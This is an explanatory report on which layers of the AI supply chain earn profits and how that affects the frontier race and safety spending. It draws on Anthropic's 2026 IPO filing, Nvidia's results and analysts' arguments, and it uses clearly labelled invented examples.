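# How the Distribution of AI Profits Affects the Frontier Race and AI Safety

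## What are the layers of the AI industry, and why might it matter which one profits?

The artificial intelligence industry is a supply chain. Chip makers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent computing capacity to the developers of AI models. Developers sell the use of their models to software firms, which sell products to businesses and the public. Each company keeps part of what the final customer pays. This division matters for AI safety because the developers of the most capable models use their revenue, or money from investors who expect future revenue, to fund training and safety research and to cover the cost of any decision to wait.

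People who study the dangers of AI have mostly paid little attention to which layer of the industry profits. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) observed that national security experts had followed technical progress more closely than companies' commercial strategies. When those experts did consider commerce, they mainly asked whether competition to release new models tempts developers to cut corners on safety. Gertz and Kilcrease regard that as one of several ways commercial incentives could matter. They draw on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews, and expressly decline to argue that any given market structure causes better or worse outcomes. Most claims about profit and AI safety are similarly arguments about incentives that don't establish cause and effect,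 though company accounts have begun to provide figures for some of the steps.

### Five layers, and companies that span them

A layer is one stage of the supply chain. For following the money, five are useful:

- **Chips:** the specialised processors on which AI models run.
- **Cloud computing:** data centres full of those chips, which companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out.
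- **Models:** large general-purpose systems that other firms can adapt to many tasks.
- **Applications:** products built on a model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant.
- **Distribution:** established routes to customers, such as an operating system, an office suite, a search engine or a cloud marketplace.

Economists divide the AI supply chain differently. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, count training data as a layer but not distribution, while Gertz and Kilcrease combine chips and cloud into a single infrastructure layer. This report treats distribution as a separate layer because a company that already has the customers can charge others for reaching them.

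A single company can also operate in several layers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) analysed the annual filings of the largest listed American AI firms and found that each operated in about two layers in the early 2000s and, more recently, in three to four (its five layers include data tools). Google makes chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and owns a search engine and an email service. It can therefore cross-subsidise, using profits from one business, such as advertising, to pay for another, such as model training.

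Google's model division is a frontier lab, meaning a company or division that trains models among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs, meaning frontier labs with no parent company whose other businesses can fund them. Independent labs can still have close ties to larger companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, for example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

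### One purchase, followed down the chain

Suppose an insurer pays $100 a month for each programmer who uses a coding assistant (all figures here are invented). The insurer buys through a cloud marketplace where it already has an account, and the marketplace charges the assistant's maker, an application firm, $10 for the sale. The application firm pays $70 to the frontier lab whose model writes the code.

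The lab rents compute, the capacity to train and run models, from a cloud company. It spends $20 on inference (running the finished model to answer the programmers' requests) and $40 on research and training the next model. Staff and everything else cost another $20. The cloud company bought its chips earlier and counts $30 of their purchase price as a cost of this month's work.

Two measures of profit matter. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers. Operating profit is what remains after also subtracting all other running costs, including research and training, but not financing items such as interest.

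| Layer | Revenue | Direct cost of serving | Gross profit | Other running costs | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution (marketplace) | $10 | $1 | $9 | $1 | $8 |
| Application firm | $100 | $70 | $30 | $35 | –$5 |
| Frontier lab | $70 | $20 | $50 | $60 | –$10 |
| Cloud company | $60 | $40 | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $30 | $8 | $22 | $4 | $18 |

The application firm has the most revenue, the lab has the largest gross profit and the chip maker has the largest operating profit, so the answer to "who makes the money in AI?" depends on the measure. The revenues add up to $270, although the insurer paid only $100, because firms count money that they then pay to their suppliers. Real payments pass down the chain in the same way. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary by Cape Fear Advisors on OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, says that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion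 in costs went to Microsoft.

The lab's row shows a loss even though the lab takes in $70 from the insurer and spends only $20 serving it. The loss comes from building the next model. If the lab cancelled that $40 of research and training compute, it would show an operating profit of $30 this month, and it could keep doing so until the customer left for a rival's better model, which might happen soon. Gertz and Kilcrease note that within a few months of a leading model's release, competitors usually bring out a more capable one, and somebody else publishes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) that performs about as well as the original. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to pay for training again with each new model.

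Anthropic's accounts follow this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from the company's October 2026 prospectus that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of first-half revenue after serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing, but still made an operating loss, mainly because of research and development. Part of the difference between 85 and 66 cents is the cut that cloud resellers take. Anthropic books this cut under sales and marketing, so its gross profit includes money that the distribution layer collects. The invented table treats the marketplace's $10 the same way.

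### Earned profit, expected profit and outside capital

The two losses in the table total $15. Investors supplied that money, not the insurer, and some of it went through the lab to the cloud company and the chip maker, which report it as revenue and profit. A layer can therefore earn real profits from a boom even if final customers do not yet cover the boom's costs.

Three different things go by the name of "AI profits" in arguments about safety.

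Earned profit is what remains of customers' payments after costs in a period that has ended. The amount depends on which measure of profit is used. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, an operating loss of $0.7 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the net loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments, which had risen in value because investors thought the company was worth more. The $80.7 billion loss is therefore not proof that Anthropic cannot afford safety work.

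Expected profit is what investors believe a company will earn later, and it is reflected in what they will pay for its shares. It can change sharply even while customers spend the same amount. In October 2026, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

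Outside capital is money from investors, lenders or suppliers. A company can't pay its bills with expected profit, but it can use that expectation to raise outside capital. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the company as having raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, when it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That very large cushion did not come from customers. Some providers of capital have their own reasons to invest, since a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. Amazon, for example, has agreed to finance Anthropic with up to $15 billion while selling it cloud services and chips, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026).

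Confusing current profit with expected profit, or investment with income, leads to bad arguments about the race. Expected profit can drive a race for years before anyone earns anything, so the labs' losses don't show that profit isn't driving this one. Nor do the billions the labs have raised show that they can afford to slow down. Investors put that money in because they expect growth, and a long delay could lower the expectations that the next round of funding depends on.

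### What the money might change

Race intensity is how much rival developers spend, and how much caution they give up, to lead or keep up. Either can increase without the other. A lab could double its training budget and still run every safety test, and two labs with little money could skip their tests to save a few weeks.

Safety capacity is the money, compute, staff, time and authority that a developer can devote to making its systems safe, including the ability to delay. Money pays for staff and compute. It gives a developer more time only if customers and rivals allow it, and it doesn't provide authority, which depends on who inside or outside the company can order a halt. Some of this capacity never appears in a safety budget. For example, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed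 training a powerful new model over security concerns, and a developer that delays mostly gives up sales and progress.

Profit could act on race intensity and safety capacity as a means, as a motive and as a source of control.

As a means, profit funds both training and safety, so the two compete for the same money. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safety guardrails take up 5 to 16 percent of the compute that leading models use for inference. On the invented lab's $20 inference bill, that is $1 to $3.20. A lab with $50 of gross profit could easily afford this, but if its price fell to $22, its gross profit would be $2, which is less than the top of that range.

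The prospect of profit motivates AI developers before any of them has earned it. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that it sees a $40 trillion market in knowledge work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). The prospect of such a large market also motivates rival developers and their backers. But Gertz and Kilcrease argue that if cheap imitators quickly copy each advance, the leading labs will have little commercial reason to spend huge sums on the next one.

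Profits affect who controls a lab's decisions. A lab that covers its own costs can turn down an investor's demands, while one that needs its cloud supplier's money next month may not be able to. But legal structure can separate votes from profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested people that generally elects and removes a majority of the board through shares with no economic rights. It also says the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters through a single share that earns nothing. A supplier can still have influence without votes. Frost and colleagues point out that the largest AI firms can set the terms on which others get critical inputs.

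A single change can improve safety through some of these links and worsen it through others. If competition forces the invented lab to cut its price from $70 to $50 and everything else in the table stays fixed, the application firm's $5 loss becomes a $15 profit, and the lab's loss grows from $10 to $30. The lab then has less to spend on training, which may slow the race, and less to spend on safety, which may make the models it does train more dangerous. Developing models also looks less profitable, so some potential rivals may stay out. The lab must raise another $20 from outside, and if the cloud company provides it, the cloud company gains a say in what happens next. Whether the public ends up safer depends on the relative size of these effects, which income statements don't show. A lab inside a company like Google might change little, because advertising revenue could cover the shortfall.

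### Can profitable labs afford care, or do they just race harder?

Those who welcome profitable labs argue that safety work costs money and that a firm fighting for survival will spend less on it. Gertz and Kilcrease give this view some support. They expect companies to be less willing to pay an "alignment tax", meaning the cost of safety measures and of testing models by attacking them, in a wide-open market where competitors do not bear the same cost. They add that businesses and governments are more averse to risk than consumers are, so a lab that depends on them for revenue has a commercial reason to be cautious too. These arguments about incentives show that a financially secure lab could spend more on safety, but they leave open whether any lab does.

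The opposing view is that labs use their profits to fund a larger race. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that even when inference becomes profitable, labs "cannot stop and harvest" and have an incentive to put every dollar into the next training run. They cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a lab whose profits double every year still falls behind, because after three years its profits have grown eightfold and the cost of a run almost fourteenfold. Their historical example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue in staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

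A cost trend and one precedent make the reinvestment argument plausible, but they don't show what any lab does with an extra dollar. Garicano and Saa-Requejo were also writing about who captures the value of AI and what middle powers should do about it. Their argument supports a conclusion about safety only if the reader adds the premise that larger or more rushed training runs are more dangerous.

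Both views can be true of the same lab, and much depends on whether its rivals are also profitable. A lab that alone earns a comfortable margin and has a clear lead can use part of that lead for testing without losing its place. But if several labs with similar models all earn comfortable margins, each can match the others' spending, and the extra money gives none of them more time. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the gap between frontier models as small. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in hand, yet thezvi reads its prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins.

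## Which layer is earning the profits in 2026?

Chip makers earn by far the most. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, made a net profit of $65.3 billion, about twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Among the independent labs, Anthropic stayed close to break-even in 2026 and OpenAI lost money. Analysts disagree about whether the labs' position in the supply chain will keep their profits low or whether they have started to take profits from their suppliers. The answer affects how much we should rely on labs to pay for caution out of their own earnings.

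### The figures by layer

The available figures vary in quality. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 are audited, but its quarterly results for 2026 are not, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Ed Zitron, a technology writer, made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times then verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nvidia's quarterly figures come from the company itself.

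| Company and layer | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8bn | 74.8% | — (net profit $65.3bn) | Company-stated |
| Nvidia (chips) | Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2bn | 75.0% | $63.7bn | Company-stated |
| Anthropic (models) | January–June 2026 | $16.3bn | about 85% | –$0.7bn | Company-stated, unaudited |
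| Anthropic (models) | April–June 2026 only | $11.6bn | — | $1.0bn | Company-stated, unaudited |
| Anthropic (models) | July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | — | –$0.6bn | Company-stated, unaudited |
| OpenAI (models) | 2025 | $13.1bn | — | –$20.9bn | Audited, leaked |

Nvidia kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit in the quarter to July, compared with 8 cents for Anthropic in its best quarter. In dollars, Nvidia's operating profit was about 65 times as large. Operating profit is a fairer measure here than net profit, which can include gains on investments. In the quarter to April, Nvidia's net profit of $58.3 billion was larger than its operating profit of $53.5 billion, so it must have had a lot of income from outside its operations.

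Under accounting rules, a chip maker also records its profit sooner than its customers record their costs. Suppose a cloud company buys $50 billion of processors that it expects to use for five years. At a 75 percent gross margin, the chip maker records a gross profit of $37.5 billion immediately, while the cloud company records a cost of $10 billion a year. Both can therefore look profitable long before final customers have covered the cost of the chips. Nvidia's sales depend heavily on these purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that hyperscale customers, which operate the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought the remaining $47.5 billion, almost three times as much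 as a year before.

AI profits are harder to isolate in the cloud layer, because cloud divisions rent out ordinary storage and databases as well as AI chips, but changes in their margins offer a clue. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix*, estimated that the operating margin of Amazon Web Services rose by 2.13 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because customers spent more on Claude through Bedrock, the Amazon service that resells models. Margins at other large clouds had been flat or falling for several quarters. The analysts work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of AI companies' finances, and the link to Claude is their inference. If they are right, a cloud company can profit from a lab's growth both by renting computing to the lab and by reselling its models.

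Application firms have the least public profit data of any layer, too little to justify a row in the table. Many of the best known are private and publish no accounts. Listed software companies tend to sell AI features inside older products, so their AI profits are hard to separate. Part of this layer's profit is also in the labs' accounts, since Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code, as well as access to the underlying models.

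### Anthropic's quarters

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone was higher, at about $4.7 billion, with an operating loss of about $1.7 billion (both calculated by subtracting second-quarter figures from half-year figures). In the second quarter, revenue grew almost two and a half times, and Anthropic reported its first operating profit, $974 million.

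Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added results up to the end of September. Revenue had risen by another 47 percent, but the company was back to an operating loss, of $567 million. In an explanation quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

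The short-term compute reveals more about Anthropic's position in the supply chain. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and customers wanted more than it had booked, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The company has not published the exact premium it paid, but even a small one could have mattered. If short-term compute cost 13 percent more than the same capacity under a long contract, the extra would come to about $567 million, the quarter's entire operating loss.

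Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, and its share of revenue changes so quickly that any percentage needs a date. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, or 159 percent of that year's revenue. The Indian Express put compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of revenue. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $18.8 billion for the nine months to September, or 57 percent. The difference implies that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 percent of revenue, so the ratio had at least stopped falling.

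Anthropic's gross margin was about 85 percent in the first half, so it spent only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. At least 40 of the 55 cents it spent on compute therefore went to other things, mostly research and training.

Before the filing, outsiders had to guess where that line fell. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), by the financial data company PitchBook, used data on compute to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. PitchBook had also calculated that a margin below 35 percent would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70 to 81 percent. The 44 percent estimate was about 40 points below the later figure, which suggests that outside estimates of gross margin deserve little weight when a lab hasn't published accounts.

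Some observers already consider Anthropic profitable. One of them, thezvi, points to its second-quarter operating profit and its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. A company can have an operating loss and still have positive cash flow, because paying staff in shares counts as an expense but uses no cash. Cash flow is arguably the better guide to whether a lab can pay for safety work this year. But shares are still a cost to the existing owners, and a lab that could no longer pay staff in shares would need to pay them in cash.

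### How a rising valuation became an $80.7 billion loss

A $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes made up most of Anthropic's first-half net loss. In a simplified example of how such a charge arises, an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, on a note that the investor can later swap for 1 percent of the shares. A year later the company is worth $500 billion, so the note can be swapped for shares worth $5 billion. The company raises the debt on its books from $1 billion to $5 billion and records the extra $4 billion as a loss, though no money has left the company. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they own less of the company than they would have if it had raised the money later at the higher price.

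Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* describes the $72.4 billion as a one-time charge, but Anthropic has recorded such a charge every year as its valuation climbed. Hindustan Times reports charges of $1 billion for 2023, $5.4 billion for 2024 and $34.3 billion for 2025. By the end of September 2026, the year's charges had reached $94.3 billion of a $104 billion net loss, according to CNN Chile. Another $10.4 billion came mainly from accounting for financing deals with partners.

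Anthropic's net result can also worsen while its business improves, or the reverse. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the same half-year as the $80.7 billion net loss. In the third quarter its operating result got worse, yet the net loss was only $23.3 billion. If investors decided Anthropic was worth much less, the same accounting rule would produce a gain.

### Are the labs squeezed, or are they taking the profits?

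Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the model layer is a bad place to make money, partly because customers can easily leave. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but nothing similar holds a business to a language model. The business sends text to the model and gets text back, and it can change provider by editing a setting and keep its own data. Open-weight models also limit what a lab can charge, even if all the leading labs raise their prices together. When they wrote, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the small units of text by which labs meter use), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

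The labs' suppliers are in a much stronger position. The newest AI processors depend on N3, a production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI processors will take 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC that a newcomer could not match soon. On this view, AI may create enormous value, but competition between labs passes much of it to customers, and scarce chips let suppliers take much of the rest.

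Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow for an exception. Google beat Microsoft in search without network effects to lock users in, because more searches improved its results, which attracted more searches. A lab might gain a similar lead in some kinds of work, and they name coding as a possible example. This exception matters a lot for Anthropic, since much of its growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software.

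*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, SemiAnalysis, 1 May 2026) argued that the labs were already "capturing all the value". According to the article, infrastructure companies took the profits from 2023 to 2025, while labs were known for bad margins. Then, in December 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) began to work well enough that businesses would pay far more for them.

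The cost of producing each token was falling at the same time. In SemiAnalysis's tests, Nvidia's newer GB300 system, at its best settings, produced about 17 times as many tokens as the older H100, at a total cost per chip about 70 percent higher. Each token therefore cost about a tenth as much. Although Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, Nishball and colleagues estimate that its gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent in early 2026.

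They give two reasons why competition won't wipe out these margins. First, open-weight models are still noticeably worse at real office work, so a cheap one like Kimi K2.6 puts little pressure on the price of Opus. Second, compute is so scarce that no lab can serve the whole market, and a lab that is turning customers away has little reason to undercut its rivals.

SemiAnalysis isn't a neutral observer, because it sells its estimates to investors and had been spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year. But the accounts support one of its figures. The article put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $44 billion, and the company's revenue for the quarter then under way, multiplied by four, was $46 billion.

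Both arguments describe suppliers that could charge more and choose not to. Nishball and colleagues calculated that a cloud company would need to charge $4.92 an hour for each of Nvidia's new Rubin processors to earn its usual return. At the price per unit of computing that customers already paid for older chips, the same processor would be worth up to $12.25 an hour. Nvidia could take much of that difference by raising its own prices. The analysts suggest that it holds back to avoid trouble with competition authorities and to keep customers from moving to other chips, and they doubt that this restraint will last. Garicano and Saa-Requejo believe the suppliers are keeping prices down to enlarge the market and will take their profits later. So both sides accept that a handful of suppliers could take a large part of the labs' margins. They disagree mainly about whether a cheaper or better rival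 can draw customers away.

The second quarter of 2026 went as SemiAnalysis had predicted. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo published, Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of around $559 million for the quarter. It beat both figures, exceeding the profit forecast by almost 75%. Garicano and Saa-Requejo had also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected to return to losses later in the year, which it did in the third quarter.

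The third-quarter loss supports the squeeze argument's claim about suppliers, but there is much less sign of a squeeze from customers. Anthropic paid more for compute because it was scarce, although that pressure could ease as capacity under its cheaper long contracts arrives. The company did not blame lower prices for the loss, and its net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

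That growth doesn't show that customers are locked in. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, The Indian Express reported, and many of them can cut their spending by using Claude less. thezvi attributes the third quarter's slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. If he is right, customers switch when a rival's model is better, even if they don't yet switch for a lower price.

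Nvidia's results contradict the claim that labs capture "all the value." Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters. At an 85 percent gross margin, that would have added about $5.8 billion of gross profit. Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, added about $11 billion of gross profit between its April and July quarters. Anthropic's gain was large for a single lab, at about half of Nvidia's, but Nvidia still gained more. The gap is wider for operating profit, which rose by $10.2 billion at Nvidia and improved by $2.6 billion at Anthropic.

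The claim is also mostly about one lab. According to Mint, OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic was making its second-quarter profit. The two companies looked much more alike a year earlier. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2025 was about twice its revenue, a worse ratio than OpenAI's for that year. For the same months of 2026, the loss was about 4 percent of revenue.

A lab's finances can evidently improve very fast, and they may worsen just as fast. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected Anthropic to stay profitable for another quarter or two and then return to losses, Hindustan Times reported. The two quarters suggest that a leading lab can earn large gross profits, at least while customers prefer its models to the alternatives, but they don't yet show that it can keep much of this money after paying for the compute needed to stay in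 the lead.

### What the accounts cannot show

Google, Microsoft and Meta develop AI models, but their published results don't show how much profit they make from this work. Google earns money from Gemini through cloud contracts and subscriptions, and perhaps through better search advertising. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so part of the return appears as advertising revenue. SemiAnalysis sells estimates for individual business lines, including Google's sales of access to Gemini, based on a model of the company's finances.

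Even full access to Google's books might not show which layer earns the profit, because that depends on what one part of the company charges another. Suppose a model division has revenue of $12 billion and uses computing that costs its parent $10 billion to provide. The division makes a $2 billion profit if the parent charges it at cost, but a $4 billion loss if the parent charges the $16 billion that an outside customer would pay. The parent's total profit is the same either way. This makes it hard to say whether a lab inside a large company is profitable on its own or subsidized by the rest of the company.

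AI companies' accounts also leave out what customers gain, and customers may be the biggest winners. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the value of AI to go to organisations that redesign their work around it. An insurer that did this well would report lower costs, but its results would not show that the savings came from AI.

An income statement for one quarter also shows little about a company's future obligations. Anthropic has contracted for about $895 billion in future purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and most of that cost will appear in its income statements only in later years.

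A stricter company would refuse some of the revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss for the period. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, and expects their share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves.

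## Do model developers' profits pay for larger training runs?

Profits partly pay for larger training runs, but mostly after developers have ordered the compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's gross profit was more than twice what it spent on compute for research and training. But Anthropic had ordered most of that compute a year or more earlier, when it had almost no gross profit. Labs order compute because they expect profits, rely on investors' money to make the orders credible, and learn later whether revenue from customers will cover the cost. A bigger budget doesn't guarantee a bigger training run, because most research compute seems to go to experiments.

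### How a profitable model can leave its maker with a loss

Suppose a lab spends 1 on training a model and earns a gross profit of 2 from it the following year. The model has earned 1 more than it cost to train. But if the lab spends 5 on training the next model in that same year, it loses 3 that year. The table continues this pattern, with each model costing five times as much to train as the last and earning a gross profit of twice its training cost. The table excludes staff and all other expenses.

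| Year | Gross profit from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | –1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | –3 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | –15 |
| 4 | 50 | 125 | –75 |
| 4, if training costs stop growing | 50 | 25 | +25 |

If each model returns *r* times its training cost, and the next model costs *g* times as much, gross profit covers *r/g* of the next training bill. In this example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 5, so gross profit covers 40 percent. Investors have to supply the rest, an amount that grows from 3 to 15 to 75. The lab breaks even when *g* falls to *r*. If training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite, a model that returned twice its cost would cover 83 percent of the next bill.

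A lab's loss can therefore mean that its models earn too little or that it is scaling up quickly, and an outsider can't tell which from the annual result alone.

### Amodei's account of lab economics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, described the same cycle to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the lab also spends $10 billion on the next model this year, so it loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei said these numbers were stylised and not Anthropic's own.

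He also argued that a lab has limited control over its profit in any given year. It has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, before it knows how much of that compute customers will want. In a second example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on inference (serving customers) and half on training. Customers pay $150 billion, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The table adds a weak year and a strong year, with the same $3 of revenue for each dollar spent on inference.

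| Compute that customers use | Revenue | Compute left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30bn (weak demand) | $90bn | $70bn | –$10bn |
| $50bn (as forecast) | $150bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| $70bn (strong demand) | $210bn | $30bn | $110bn |

A lab has the least compute left for training in its most profitable year. On this account, its profit can pay for a larger run only after the lab has used the money to order more capacity.

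A developer that orders too much compute can go bankrupt. Amodei said that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued for two years, revenue would reach $1 trillion, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came in at even $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. Fortune (2026) also reported that he thought even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. He was confident that extremely capable AI would arrive within a few years but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, so he ordered less compute than his technical forecast alone would justify.

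Patel objected that if AI progresses as fast as Amodei expects, a lab should put far more than half its compute into research and never show a profit. Amodei replied that returns diminish, since raising the training share from 50 to 70 percent would cost another $20 billion and give the lab only 1.4 times as much training compute. That money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also expects the few leading labs to reach a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few competing firms each choose how much to produce and prices stay above cost. Patel pointed out that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei said this was because training costs were still multiplying, and that they would eventually level off because "at some point you run out of money in the economy."

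In terms of the first table, Amodei expects *g* to fall while *r* holds up. Patel doubts that *r* will hold up. He said that if a lab stopped training new models, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model.

Anthropic's later accounts fit Amodei's description in one quarter but less well in the next. Tom's Hardware reported that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic linked the improvement to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand exceeded the forecast, and Anthropic made a profit. In the third quarter, demand again exceeded capacity, but Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute, which contributed to an operating loss. So a lab whose demand exceeds its capacity doesn't have to take compute from its researchers if it is willing to pay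 for more.

Small changes in compute spending can also determine whether a lab reports a profit. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), calculated that spending about 7 percent less on compute would have eliminated Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026, if nothing else had changed.

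### A few months to recover the cost

Developers have to earn back a model's training cost before rivals catch up, as the policy writer Dean Ball argued in June 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). He wrote that labs recover a significant fraction of the cost in the few months after release, and that margins then shrink as competitors arrive. He was criticising US government limits on access to frontier models, and he warned that every week of delay shortens the time labs have before competitors arrive.

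Suppose the model that cost 1 to train earns its gross profit of 2 evenly over nine months, then stops earning when a rival releases a new model. If the lab launches three months late, it has only six months of sales, and gross profit falls by a third, to 1.33. The training cost is still 1, so the surplus falls by two thirds, from 1 to 0.33. The lab then needs 3.67 from investors to train its next model, up from 3. Each week of delay costs the lab about 2.6 percent of the original gross profit.

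This assumes that the rival's launch date is fixed and that the delay brings in no extra earnings from the lab's older model. If the rival also had to wait, or the older model earned more in the meantime, the delay would cost less.

The same example breaks even after four and a half months, which leaves little margin for error. Dubach objects in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that Amodei's per-model return might never materialise if open-source alternatives match a $10 billion model six months later.

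Some evidence suggests that a model's lifetime can be too short for its developer to recover what it spent on research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's gross margin was about 30 percent during GPT-5's lifetime of about four months. Salaries, marketing and other operating costs used up nearly all of the gross profit. Even before subtracting those costs, Epoch AI found, the gross profit was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch.

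That result depends on what counts as the cost of a model. Epoch AI compared GPT-5's earnings with all of OpenAI's research and development spending in those four months, some of which may have helped later models. GPT-5 would look better against the cost of its final training run alone, which is much lower. A model can therefore earn back the cost of its final training run without covering the developer's research and development spending over the same period.

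### Where has the money come from?

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it, according to a prospectus passage that thezvi quotes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reported that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves among non-bank companies.

Over its whole history, then, Anthropic had spent only about $9.4 billion more than it took in from sources other than fundraising. It spent $16.3 billion on compute in the 18 months to June 2026 alone, so customers must have paid for a good part of that compute. The comparison is rough because Anthropic pays staff partly in shares and, as Muppidi and Hirsch noted, earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026.

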